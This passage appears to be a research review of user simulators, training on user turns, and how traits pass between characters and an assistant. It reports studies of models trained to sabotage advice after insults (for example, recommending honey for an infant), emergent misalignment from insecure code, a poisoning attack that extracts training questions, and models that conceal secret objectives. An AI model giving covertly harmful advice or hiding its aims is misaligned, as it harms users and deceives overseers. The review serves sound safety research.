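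Detectors of this kind learn mainly from text that assistants have written, so a high score is better evidence that the assistant's style is missing than that a person's style is present. The result on staying in role is more robust, partly because it doesn't depend on UserLM's specific training method. USP-8b, an earlier model that other researchers trained on user turns from a different collection, stayed in role 98% of the time. However, it scored only 21 for ending conversations, so that skill seems to need explicit training, much as an assistant needs the end-of-turn token among its training targets.

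### What a chat model brings with it

Naous and colleagues also trained simulators that started from the chat versions of the same two models. The data and the loss were the same, so any difference comes from what the model had learned before this training. The 8B simulator had a perplexity of 27.3 on PRISM when it started from the chat model, compared with 7.4 with the intent and 14.9 without it when it started from the base model. Starting from the chat model instead of the base model also lowered the detector's confidence that the author was human from 80% to 57% and raised the overlap with the intent from 2.7% to 8.9%. The simulator that started from the chat model was slightly better at staying in role and sticking to the request.

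So training on a million examples of users' behaviour didn't fully remove the effect of the earlier assistant training. This is the paper's most direct evidence that training a model as an assistant also changes what it writes when it takes the user's role.

The effect doesn't appear everywhere. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 87,677 support chats from a telecommunications company. They then trained a classifier to tell generated customer messages from real ones. Its accuracy was 86% for the simulator built from the base model and 78% for the one built from the chat model, where 50% would be guessing, so the chat model was the better starting point. Each training example opens with a description of the customer's problem and personality. A chat model has more practice at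 following such descriptions, which may outweigh any leftover assistant style, particularly in a model this small.

### How prompted assistants fail as users

*Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of prompted simulators. Twelve of the researchers wrote 50 prompts, 46 of which worked reliably. They gave each of those 46 to nine open chat models, along with the opening exchange from each of 2,000 WildChat conversations. The model had to predict whether the person would write again and, if so, write the message. The researchers compared the resulting 828,000 simulated responses with the real ones on 21 measures of wording, grammar, meaning and style.

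The models failed most clearly at ending conversations. People stopped after the first reply in 62% of these conversations, whereas the models carried on 87% to 99% of the time. The models' F1 scores for predicting an ending ranged from 0.02 to 0.21, compared with 0.55 for a coin flip and 0.60 for human annotators on the same task. A simulator that always stopped would score about 0.77, so the low scores mostly reflect how rarely the models stopped. The best and worst prompts did not differ significantly here.

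The case against the models is weaker on wording and style. Their messages only loosely resembled what the real person wrote, but so did those of the human annotators, who beat the models only on grammar. A stranger's next message is hard to guess. The models' narrow range is a stronger criticism. In a larger run on 100,000 conversations, they came closest to people who were polite, wrote at length and made few typos, which is roughly how assistants write. After a chatbot had explained a probability calculation about blood pressure, one simulated user replied, "I feel a sense of wonder at the intricacies of the human experience."

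Ivey and colleagues doubt that assistant training is the main cause. They tried the base versions of three of the models and found them better at ending conversations but no better in style. That seems at odds with the UserLM results, but the UserLM experiment trained its base models on a million examples. Ivey and colleagues only prompted theirs, with instructions that had worked well for chat models, and base models are poor at following instructions. A base model may learn the user's role better than a chat model does, even if it plays the role poorly before training.

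The perplexity figures in the UserLM paper fit this reading. Before any training on user turns, the base version of Llama 3 8B predicted users' messages slightly worse than the chat version did (40.9 against 36.3 on PRISM, when given the user's intent), probably because base models have seen few or no role tags.

Larger chat models aren't reliably better at simulating users either. In Naous and colleagues' results, GPT-4o beats the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three of the six tests, and Llama 3 8B beats the 1B model on three as well, though two of those wins are tiny. That looks more like no effect of size than a harmful one, so it doesn't quite support the claim in their abstract that better assistants make worse simulators. A later paper by Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), compared three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. It scored how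 closely the models matched the statistics of real users' text, where 1 is a perfect match. Between 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.51 for prompted chat models but rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for base models fine-tuned on user turns.

In the same work, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 238,636 follow-up messages from real users in WildChat, and classed 14% as criticism of the assistant and about 1% as praise. A simulator that keeps thanking the assistant is therefore a poor model of these users. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) cites several recent studies in which simulators wrote long, polite messages full of explanation even when asked to speak as someone else.

 

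*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* points out that testing agents with such simulators instead of people will tend to overrate the agents.

Not all of this cooperativeness comes from assistant training, though. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes 220 test cases in which a pushy agent tries to talk a simulated customer out of their goal, with tactics such as false urgency. Lower scores mean more resistance. The prompted chat model Qwen3-32B scored 66.4 when it answered directly and 12.3 when it reasoned before each reply. A 32B simulator trained for the purpose scored 4.5, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model given only a prompt, scored 4.1. A model can evidently give in because it answers without reasoning first, and a prompted model that does reason can resist about as well as a trained simulator.

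### What a simulator does to the assistant it talks to

A poor simulation of the user can make an assistant look better than it is. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt 65 maths and programming tasks in conversation with different simulated users. It succeeded 74.6% of the time when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% of the time when UserLM-8b did.

They consider the lower figure more realistic, but part of the gap comes from how they set up the test. They discarded any UserLM message longer than 25 words, because long messages tended to reveal the whole problem at once, and they stopped UserLM from ending conversations. UserLM also revealed somewhat less of the necessary information than the GPT simulators did, and in 44% of cases it added demands not in the original task. Real users do these things too, but without real users attempting the same tasks, nobody can tell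 which figure is closer to the truth.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) did involve real people. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to earn higher scores from two judge models that rated whole conversations. The copies differed only in the simulated user they trained with. All the simulators came from the same 14B chat model, but some had only a prompt, while one had further training on user turns from WildChat.

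They then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side. People preferred the assistant trained with the basic prompted simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the prompted simulator 57.3% of the time.

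The automatic tests suggest why. WildBench is a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, each with a checklist for judging the answer. The last two columns give the judges' scores out of 100 in simulated conversations. The final column uses a simulator fine-tuned on a later batch of WildChat data, and none of the assistants had trained with that simulator.

| Simulator used in training | WildBench checklist items met | Score with the basic prompted simulator | Score with an unfamiliar fine-tuned simulator |
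|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Basic prompt | 53.6% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Prompted, after a real opening message | 56.6% | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Prompted, with assigned personalities | 57.7% | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on user turns | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.8 |

All four trained assistants look equally good when the basic prompted simulator plays the user, and differences appear only when the user behaves more like a person. A larger prompted simulator brought no significant gain on WildBench, but a larger fine-tuned one did, raising the checklist score from 60.7% at 7B to 64.8% at 32B. The advantage was greatest in creative writing and not significant in maths and coding, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of how the user talks.

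WildBench slightly favours the fine-tuned simulator because its requests come from the same source as the simulator's training data. The test with real people doesn't have this problem, but it covered only writing tasks.

A later comparison by Naous and colleagues, in their work with Gemma, found a much smaller benefit. They trained a 1.5B assistant and measured it on the same benchmark. According to the same outside judge, it met 28.8% of checklist items before training, 39.8% after training with a prompted simulator and 40.6% after training with a fine-tuned one. Their best version, whose simulator also rated each reply, reached 41.4%. The prompted simulator therefore accounts for most of the gain. Every conversation in this experiment began with a real user's opening message, which gave the prompted simulator fewer chances to make mistakes, and the assistant was half the size of the earlier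 one.

### Making a chat model continue the user's turn

A prompted simulator receives instructions about how users behave, so its failures could come from the instructions. A more direct method is to open a user turn in the chat template and let the model write it.

In August 2026, a researcher tried this informally with two open chat models, Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 4 31B, by writing the beginning of a user's message and letting the model continue it. Qwen still produced plausible users. When the message began as a question in broken English about installing Python software, Qwen continued in broken English, perhaps a little more tidily. When it began as a plan to build a bomb, Qwen continued with potentially harmful text much more readily than it does as an assistant, though it also recast the plan as curiosity about the theory. Some of its simulated users also began to work through their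 own questions with "okay" and "hmm", as Qwen does in its private reasoning.

Google's Gemma mostly failed to write the user's side. It either repeated one word endlessly or switched to the assistant's voice and offered to help during the user's turn. The researcher guesses that Gemma has had heavier training as an assistant. The test used a handful of samples from two models and reported no counts, so it shows that these behaviors can happen but not how often.

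*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) tested how 11 open models write the user's side of a conversation. Each model answered a benchmark question and then generated the next user turn. A judge model counted that turn as a genuine follow-up if it reacted to something in the conversation. Genuine follow-ups were rare when the software always picked the most likely token. On school maths problems, five of the eight Qwen3.5 models produced none, even though the largest solved 97% of the problems.

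The models failed in different ways. Qwen3.5 models repeated the original question in 79% of cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss models repeated or paraphrased the assistant's answer in 70%. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, most often wrote the kind of planning notes an assistant writes before answering (43%). The last two failures resemble Gemma's, in that the models kept writing as the assistant in the user's turn.

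These models have not necessarily lost the ability to write as users. Sampling less likely tokens more often raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate of genuine follow-ups on the maths problems from 0% to 22%. Cutting off the end of the assistant's answer raised GLM-4.7's rate from 1% to 55%, and its follow-ups often asked for the rest of the answer. The benchmark questions are also an odd setting, because a person who has just received the right answer to a maths problem would usually leave. Qwen3.5-2B wrote genuine follow-ups after only 1 to 2% of the harder benchmark questions, but in 37% of health conversations where the original user had written another message.

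Shekkizhar and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 multi-turn conversations about maths, with loss only on the assistant's replies. The model still became much better at writing user messages. Genuine follow-ups rose from 1–2% to 46–48% on two benchmarks unrelated to the training data, and from 37% to 54% in the health conversations.

The model may have learned from the masked user turns as context, since predicting good replies in a long conversation requires tracking what the user is reacting to. Or the training may just have broken its habit of repeating the question. Its accuracy on school maths fell from 63% to 40%, so the training clearly disrupted much else. A faulty mask that included the user turns in the loss would also produce a jump like this, so it would be worth repeating the experiment with a token-by-token check of the mask.

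### From the user's turn to the assistant's

Two conclusions seem fairly safe. Training with loss on user turns teaches a model to write like users when it takes the user's role, and does so better than instructions do. Training a model as an assistant also affects what it writes in the user's turn. That effect can't be attributed to supervised fine-tuning alone, because finished chat models have been through several kinds of training and their developers rarely publish the loss mask.

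Including user turns in the loss need not make an assistant sound like its users, even though the assistant's style can leak into the user turns a model writes after assistant-only training. Under assistant-only training, the loss doesn't penalize changes in how the model writes user turns, so their style can drift. When a developer trains on every token, the assistant's replies are still targets, so any drift towards the users' style in those replies raises the loss.

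Of the work covered here, the customer simulators of Veyret and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model that learns both roles blends them. They turned each support chat into two training examples, each starting with a description of the role to be learned. One example had loss on the customer's turns and the other on the support worker's. The trained model could then hold a conversation with itself. In 333 votes, 16 volunteers rated conversations from the best model almost as realistic as real ones (1103 against 1111 on the Elo scale used to rank chess players), which would be unlikely if the model had blended the two speakers.

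Still, a classifier could tell these conversations from real ones 98% of the time, so they differed in ways the volunteers missed. The experiment also had no model trained only on the support worker's turns, so it can't show whether learning the customer's role changed how the model played the support worker. The UserLM experiments can't show this either, because they scored the models only as users. Experiments that plant a trait in one role and look for it in the other could test whether traits cross between speakers.

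## Whether traits of users and other characters reach the assistant

The simulators of Naous and colleagues showed that loss on user turns teaches a model to write like users when it takes their role. When a developer trains on every token, the same parameters also produce the assistant's replies. Some of the users' traits should appear in those replies if the model uses much of the same internal computation to write both speakers, but if it handles them separately, loss on user turns should change only how it writes users.

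A short calculation shows where these predictions part. Let T measure a trait in the assistant's replies, such as the probability of slang, and let L_user be the loss on the user's turns. One small training step of size η, with a prompt-loss weight of λ, changes the parameters by −ηλ∇L_user. The trait therefore changes by about

ΔT ≈ −ηλ ∇T · ∇L_user

If the parameters that affect users' words have no effect on the assistant's slang, the product is zero and learning the users' words doesn't change the assistant's slang. If learning to write slang as a user also makes slang more likely from the assistant, ΔT is positive. The loss on the replies adds another term, −η∇T · ∇L_reply, which moves the assistant back towards the style of the training replies. Shared parameters can therefore let users' slang leak into the assistant's replies, but the effect may not last because the model is also trained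 on those replies.

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, by training on user turns and then measuring the assistant's character. The evidence comes from related experiments, mostly on characters in stories and on what chat models write in the user's turn.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a theory of chat models that gives some reason to expect the assistant's traits to stay separate from those of users and other characters. In this theory, a base model learns from its documents to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, and people who use the finished model are mostly talking to that character. The idea existed before it had this name, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour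 it explains.

The theory predicts that training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt. For example, a model that learned to use archaic names for birds also began to state that the United States has 38 states. Someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century, so the training made the Assistant answer as if it lived then too.

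The Assistant reads a user's message rather than writing it, so on this theory, loss on the message should mainly refine the model's picture of users.

But under the theory, traits of other characters could still reach the Assistant. Marks and colleagues cite work that found internal features that are active when people in documents are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Strengthening one of these features in a chat model makes the Assistant behave the same way, so the model uses some of the same features for the Assistant as for people in documents.

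A model can also learn about the Assistant from text in someone else's voice. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Users often describe the assistant too, for instance when they complain that it apologises too much. A model trained with loss on user turns learns to predict those descriptions and might come to fit them, though real users' descriptions are much less consistent than the Pangolin data.

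Studies of models' internal activity also support both sharing and separation. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts preferences from a model's internal activity, on the Assistant persona alone and then applied it to other personas. An "evil" persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, yet the probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil persona's actual preferences. The model therefore seems to represent the two personas' preferences in a partly shared way. This is weak evidence for leakage, because the preferences themselves still differ.

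*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) found a clearer boundary between the Assistant and the characters in stories it writes. The paper used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare the Assistant, personas it plays on request, and story characters. The personas kept a core of features associated with the Assistant, but the story characters did not. If that boundary also stopped traits from passing from characters to the Assistant, training on stories would not change the Assistant's behaviour.

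### Traits from characters in stories

It doesn't. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that chat models took on traits of human characters in the stories they trained on.

To create each story, a language model first writes a dialogue of several exchanges between someone who wants help with an everyday task, such as planning a trip, and a knowledgeable helper. A second prompt adds narration around their words. In the training example, a user asks for a story and the assistant replies with the finished one. The user's request never mentions the trait under study, and the loss covers only the assistant's message, which contains the whole story.

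In the first experiment, the trait was sabotage. In the sabotage stories, the helper gives good advice until the other character insults them, then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. In the benign stories, nobody is rude and the advice stays good. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 stories, of which 0, 100 or 2,000 contained sabotage. They trained four models on each mixture.

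Another model then played a user in five-turn conversations on 12 new topics, such as insulin doses and a circuit breaker that keeps tripping. After training on 100 sabotage stories, 1.7% of the total, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite.

A weakness of this test is that an assistant may abandon good advice after an insult just to placate the user. A second test therefore uses fixed messages in which the insult has nothing to do with the advice. The user mentions a relevant fact before the insult and asks for advice after it. In one scenario, the user mentions having an eight-month-old son and later asks whether to stir banana or honey into his oatmeal. Honey can give infants botulism. The table shows how often the assistant gave harmful advice after an insult in both tests, for GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.6.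 Ranges cover the four scenarios of the second test.

| Sabotage stories out of 6,000 | GPT-4.1, simulated user | Kimi K2.6, simulated user | GPT-4.1, fixed messages | Kimi K2.6, fixed messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.3% | 2.6% | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| 0 | 0.9% | 5.0% | Near 0 | Up to 12.6% |
| 100 | 16% | 18.6% | Near 0 | 3.2–21.5% |
| 2,000 | At least 27.5% | 59.9% | 8.4–64.4% | 12.8–53.1% |

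With 2,000 sabotage stories, the assistant clearly picked up the trait from the characters. The evidence is weaker for 100 stories. They did change GPT-4.1, since the benign stories alone gave a rate of only 0.9%, but the effect vanished in the stricter test. Some of the 16% may come from the assistant giving in more easily rather than from the trait.

A second experiment used a trait that the characters never put into words. In the stories, a helper gives correct advice about spreadsheets while the narration hints at pleasure or distaste through a pause of the fingers or a change in posture. The researchers then asked Kimi K2.6 to choose between spreadsheet tasks and tasks that involve comforting someone. It chose spreadsheets 66% of the time after stories in which the helpers liked them, 16% after stories in which the helpers disliked them, and 43% after neutral stories. The preference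 partly extended to other tasks. Models given the stories with helpers who liked spreadsheets chose logic puzzles over recommending comforting books or films 61% of the time, compared with 32% for models given the stories with helpers who disliked them.

### Which characters have the most influence

The researchers next gave rival characters different quirks. In half of the 8,000 stories, the main character is a polite and useful helper. In the other half, the main character is dismissive or sarcastic, or asks for help instead of giving it. When someone tells them not to do something, one type of character starts talking about bees and the other about crows. They also trained models with the animals swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

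After training on stories with a polite character and a dismissive one, Kimi K2.6 showed the polite character's quirk in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When the stories instead paired a polite helper with a polite help-seeker, the character closest to a user, the model showed the helper's quirk in about 30% and the help-seeker's in about 20%. Asking for help rather than giving it therefore reduced a character's influence, but much less than being dismissive did.

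The model had also learned the dismissive character's quirk. When a system prompt told the assistant to be dismissive, the dismissive character's animal became the more common one. In another set of models, adding a rival's features (sarcasm, numbered lists, a closing sentence in French) to the system prompt one at a time mostly raised the rate of that rival's quirk at each step.

Polite and dismissive characters differ in many ways, so the researchers also ran a tighter comparison. They wrote stories with a blank for a university's name, on a mug or a sweatshirt, and filled in the blanks last so that the two groups of helpers differed only in their university. GPT-4.1 showed the quirk of helpers linked to places like Yale and MIT in 49.6% of conversations, compared with 21.7% for helpers linked to less prestigious universities. Characters can apparently resemble the assistant in qualities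 that its developers never specified, although the model may just give more weight to prestigious sources.

Several results in *Story Imprinting* suggest that the models learned more than which words follow others, such as "crows" after "don't". The insults and the harmful advice used different words in each scenario, and the spreadsheet stories contained no stated preference to copy. A simple link between words would also produce both animals at the same rate, whichever character the assistant resembled. Finally, the quirks appeared, though less often, when the trigger was in the user's first message, a position it never had in the stories.

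These points rule out simple copying of words, but they don't show that the model transfers traits between characters as such. The researchers' more modest explanation is that training on stories links the model's internal state just after the trigger to the behaviour that follows, and this link carries over to a chat to the extent that the model's state after the trigger is similar there. A polite helper's earlier lines put the model in a state more like the one it has in an ordinary chat, so that helper's quirk carries over more often.

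*Story Imprinting* notes that this is also hard to reconcile with the persona selection model. A helpful assistant would write a story when asked for one, so the example gives almost no new information about what the Assistant is like. Yet the Assistant picked up arbitrary quirks that fit no familiar type of person. The models still identified themselves as AI and mostly kept to ordinary chat, so they had not switched to playing the human character.

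### From story characters to users

The help-seeker's 20% may not be a good estimate of how much a user's traits would leak, because every character in the stories spoke inside the assistant's reply. The training made the model more likely to write about crows after the assistant's role tag, and the researchers looked for crows after that same tag. The trait had to transfer from one character to another, but not from one role tag to another. With loss on user turns, it would have to do both.

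In one variant, the researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base on the rival stories as plain documents, without a chat template or role tags. When they then used example dialogues to make the model play a helpful assistant, it showed the helpful character's quirk more often than the rival's in all five pairings. When different examples made it play a grumpy man named Fred, it showed more of the quirks of the dismissive and sarcastic characters. Traits can therefore transfer even when the story isn't an assistant's reply. However, this model had never learned that role tags separate speakers, so the experiment can't show whether the tags would stop a trait from transferring.

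It is hard to say whether traits should reach the assistant more or less readily from real user turns than from stories. Transfer from user turns might be weaker because role tags mark every change of speaker, and the assistant's own replies, which lack the users' traits, are also training targets. The training data in the story experiments contained no ordinary replies to counteract the stories. Transfer might be stronger because a user's message is closer to a chat than a story is, and traits transferred even from stories. Dilution also matters. Simple triggered behaviours survived the addition of ordinary chat data, but mixing the rival stories with data resembling ordinary pretraining text made transfer in the base model much weaker.

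If the account based on similar states is right, users who write most like an assistant would influence it most, so polite, knowledgeable users who explain things at length would have more effect than rude ones. This is roughly the opposite of the usual worry that an assistant will pick up its users' worst habits.

### The advice to train only on replies

That worry has some basis in practice, since one alignment researcher calls training on whole transcripts by far the most common mistake in empirical alignment work. The researcher advises masking everything except the assistant's turns.

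Another researcher replied with a story from 2021 about a friend who had trained a customer-service model without the mask. During a demonstration to a potential customer, the model made an extremely inappropriate sexual comment. The friend eventually worked out that a user had once said it to the model.

This is the most direct report of a user's words coming from an assistant, but it is second-hand, involves a single remark, and has no masked model for comparison. A model can memorise a sentence and repeat it in the wrong place without becoming more like the person who wrote it. The model may even have been writing a user's message, if the software failed to stop it at the end of its reply.

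There is better evidence that loss on user text encourages memorisation. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies an attack in which poisoned training examples make a model reveal other people's training questions. Across two models and two datasets, the attack always extracted fewer near-verbatim questions when the loss covered only the replies. Masking the user text in this way didn't remove the risk, though. The model may have learned some questions from the replies, since a worked solution often restates the problem.

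The researcher who told the customer-service story also doubted that training on both sides is generally a mistake in practice, because models often improve when they are also trained on a related task. The experiments with prompt-loss weights support this doubt, since some loss on the prompt often raised benchmark scores. The researcher who had given the warning replied that it was mainly meant for research, and that it would be mildly surprising if training on both sides often caused strange behaviour in ordinary commercial models.

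Other replies gave more mundane reasons for the mask. When many transcripts share a system prompt, a model may memorise it word for word. Researchers often train only a small set of added parameters, and predicting long prompts may use up their limited capacity. Both problems can arise without the assistant taking on a user's character.

For research, the mask is good practice whether or not traits leak. A researcher who trains a model on replies with a planted trait to see how the trait spreads can't interpret the result if the model also learned to write the other half of the conversation.

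### Traits that reach the user's turn

Leakage in the opposite direction, from the Assistant to the user, is better documented. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, a probability puzzle if heads and a script for poisoning a city's water supply if tails. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to write the user's next word. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variants of this test, the model favoured the task that the Assistant prefers, while its base model typically treated the coin as fair.

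One possible explanation, which they call "persona leakage", is that the Assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes. Alternatively, the model as a whole may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or it may have learned to predict conversations that go the way the Assistant would like.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) repeated the test on open models, using 400 prompts that balanced the order of the tasks and the sides of the coin. Base models put close to 50% of the probability on the harmless side. The chat version of Qwen 2.5 14B put 83% there, and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B put 54%. The bias generally grew with model size within each family, though Gemma 3 4B leaned slightly towards the harmful side.

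Supervised fine-tuning may not be the main cause of the bias. The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, released versions from each stage of its training, so Nguyen could see when the bias appeared. It was absent after supervised fine-tuning and arose in the next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. The bias never appeared in a parallel version of OLMo trained to reason, for which those pairs compared the quality of reasoning.

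Fine-tuning only on the assistant's replies can still shift the bias in what a model predicts for the user. Nguyen tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice in one field, which produces emergent misalignment (bad behaviour well beyond that field). The user messages in that training were ordinary and were excluded from the loss. Llama 3.1 8B put only about 43% of the probability on the harmless side after training on reckless sports advice, and about 42% after risky financial advice. Qwen 2.5 32B changed much less.

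These results support shared machinery, but the user-turn predictions may not reflect the Assistant's character. Safety training may make a model avoid harmful text wherever it appears. Nguyen found that the harmful tasks the assistant most disliked also tended to bias the coin most, with a correlation of 0.62 across six models. But if the model avoids harmful text in general, the worst tasks would probably still score highest on both measures. Running the test with tasks about other people, with no user or assistant involved, could help separate these explanations.

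Nor does a leak from assistant to user imply an equal leak the other way, because the training replies keep correcting the assistant's style.

Auditors have tried to exploit the difference between the user and assistant roles. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others trained a model to conceal an objective, and suggested that such a model might reveal more when it writes the user's side, because training ties the secrecy mainly to the assistant persona.

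*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on three kinds of fine-tuned model. One gives advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender. Another follows an encoded instruction without revealing it, and the third gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers began a user turn with the start of a sentence that would state the secret, let the model finish it, and had a smaller model guess the secret from the result. The guesses were right over 90% of the time for the first two kinds, though chance would give 50% for gender. The method mostly failed for the secret word, because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed that word.

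So what a model learns from training on replies can be available when it writes as a user, while its habit of concealment is at least easier to get around. But the researchers did about as well when they started the assistant's own reply with words such as "My secret is", so most of the effect may come from the half-finished sentence, regardless of the speaker.

### Replies that adapt to the user

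Users' traits could also reach an assistant even when no loss is computed on their turns, because the people or models that write the training replies adapt to the user. An informal question tends to get an informal answer. When a developer trains on that answer, its informality is part of the target, even though the loss mask excludes the question. If a reply quotes the user, the user's exact words also become part of the target.

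Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *PersonaFactory*, show how hard it is to separate this route from the others. They rewrote the user turns of existing conversations in the styles of many invented people, each with their own spelling, punctuation and emoji habits. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter base model, Apertus v1.5, on four versions of the same 79,817 conversations, computing the loss only on the assistant's turns. The last column gives the share of prompts that the model followed in full on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions.

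| Version | User's messages | Assistant's replies | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original | 67.9% |
| New replies | Original | Regenerated without a persona | 65.1% |
| New users | Restyled | Original | 64.1% |
| Released dataset | Restyled | Regenerated for the restyled user | 69.7% |

The first and third versions have the same replies, so their training targets are identical and only the masked user text differs. The score still fell by 3.8 points, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 6.7, which is good evidence that masked user messages affect what a model learns. The drop probably happened because the rewriting changed some of the requests, and probably has little to do with character. Across the released dataset, the rewriting added, dropped or changed part of the request in about a quarter of messages, and training on an old reply to a changed request teaches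 a model to follow instructions less closely.

Doan and colleagues also measured how closely the models matched their users' style. They sent 300 requests, each written in the styles of 12 users, to models trained on the released dataset and to models trained on the original conversations. The correlation between a user's emoji use and the model's was 0.39 for the released dataset and 0.13 for the original conversations. For formality, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.38.

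That comparison changes both the user's messages and the replies. The model that wrote the new replies had a description of the user in its system prompt, so its replies already suited the user. The researchers removed that description before training. They don't report the same measurement for the version with restyled user messages and original replies, which would have shown how much the masked messages contribute on their own.

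Removing the description of the user wouldn't solve the problem. In a separate comparison, Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on replies from a model that saw only the restyled messages. Its formality still followed users' formality, with a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.18 for Meta's own chat version. The two Llama models differ in many other ways, but the result makes sense if models tend to answer informal messages less formally.

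An assistant can also match a user's style without adopting it as its own. If it uses emoji with people who use them, it has learned a rule about how to respond. To show that users' habits had become part of its default persona, researchers would need to find more emoji in its replies to people who use none.

### A direct test

To test for leakage, researchers need a trait that appears only in the users' turns. They could take ordinary conversations and add a small habit to the users' messages, such as mentioning otters whenever the assistant corrects them, while leaving every reply unchanged. Because the replies were written for the original messages, they wouldn't reflect the added habit. Researchers could search the replies to confirm that it is absent.

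The researchers would then train four models from the same starting point:

| | User turns masked | Loss on user turns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | A | B |
| Users with the habit | C | D |

Using each letter for the rate at which that model's assistant shows the habit, the leak caused by loss on user turns is

(D − C) − (B − A)

The difference C − A measures what the assistant learns when the habit appears only as context. Subtracting B − A removes any general effect of training on user turns, such as a looser style that produces more remarks about animals. The reply tokens need the same weight in all four models, and the researchers should check each mask token by token.

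The test conversations should come from neutral users who never mention otters. Otherwise, an assistant that only echoes its user would look as if it had changed. The researchers should also have each model write some user turns. If D doesn't show the habit even there, it never learned it, so the habit's absence from D's replies isn't evidence that users' traits fail to reach the assistant.

The researchers could train a fifth model on the same user messages, presented as dialogue in a story within the assistant's reply. If the assistant picks up the habit in this model but not in D, the role tags or the ordinary replies in D are probably preventing the transfer. Retraining D without loss on the replies would help show which. The researchers could also compare courteous, expert users with curt ones to see whether a user's resemblance to the assistant affects transfer from real user turns,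 as a character's resemblance does in stories.

Each condition needs several training runs, because a leak of one or two points could easily be noise. A null result would also be informative, because if the habit appears in none of 1,000 independent test conversations, its true rate is probably below 0.3%.

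## How prompt text changes what the responses teach

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on narrow bad examples can cause broad bad behaviour, an effect called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on coding requests answered with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for security holes, and the replies didn't mention them. The models then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the test prompts resembled coding tasks.

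Betley and colleagues also built a control dataset with the same replies but different requests, in which users explicitly asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a course on secure coding. Models trained on it showed no broad misalignment on the standard test questions. OpenAI's fine-tuning service computes the loss only on replies, as Grant, Gillioz and colleagues note in *Shifting the Gradient* (2026). The GPT models in this comparison therefore had identical targets, and the difference in what they learned came from the masked requests.

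Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational request gives the assistant a non-malicious reason for its reply. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but that doesn't follow if a teacher asked for them. The persona selection model would also predict this.

### Inoculation prompting

If a request can keep bad replies from teaching bad character, developers could add such requests on purpose. Inoculation prompting does this by adding text to the training examples that asks for an unwanted trait, so that the model shows the trait less when the text is absent. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Nevan Wichers and colleagues published the same idea the same month.

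In their simplest experiment, the researchers rewrote the answers to school maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data taught GPT-4.1 both habits. To teach it only the capitals, they put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." in front of every example and left the questions and answers unchanged. After fine-tuning, they removed the prompt and tested the model on unrelated questions. It answered in English, often in capitals, although no training reply was in capitalized English. When they used the prompt "You always capitalize your responses." instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

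The effect depends on the test prompt. In a repeat with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version inoculated against Spanish gave capitalised English answers 75% of the time when the system prompt asked it to be concise, but 35% without that request.

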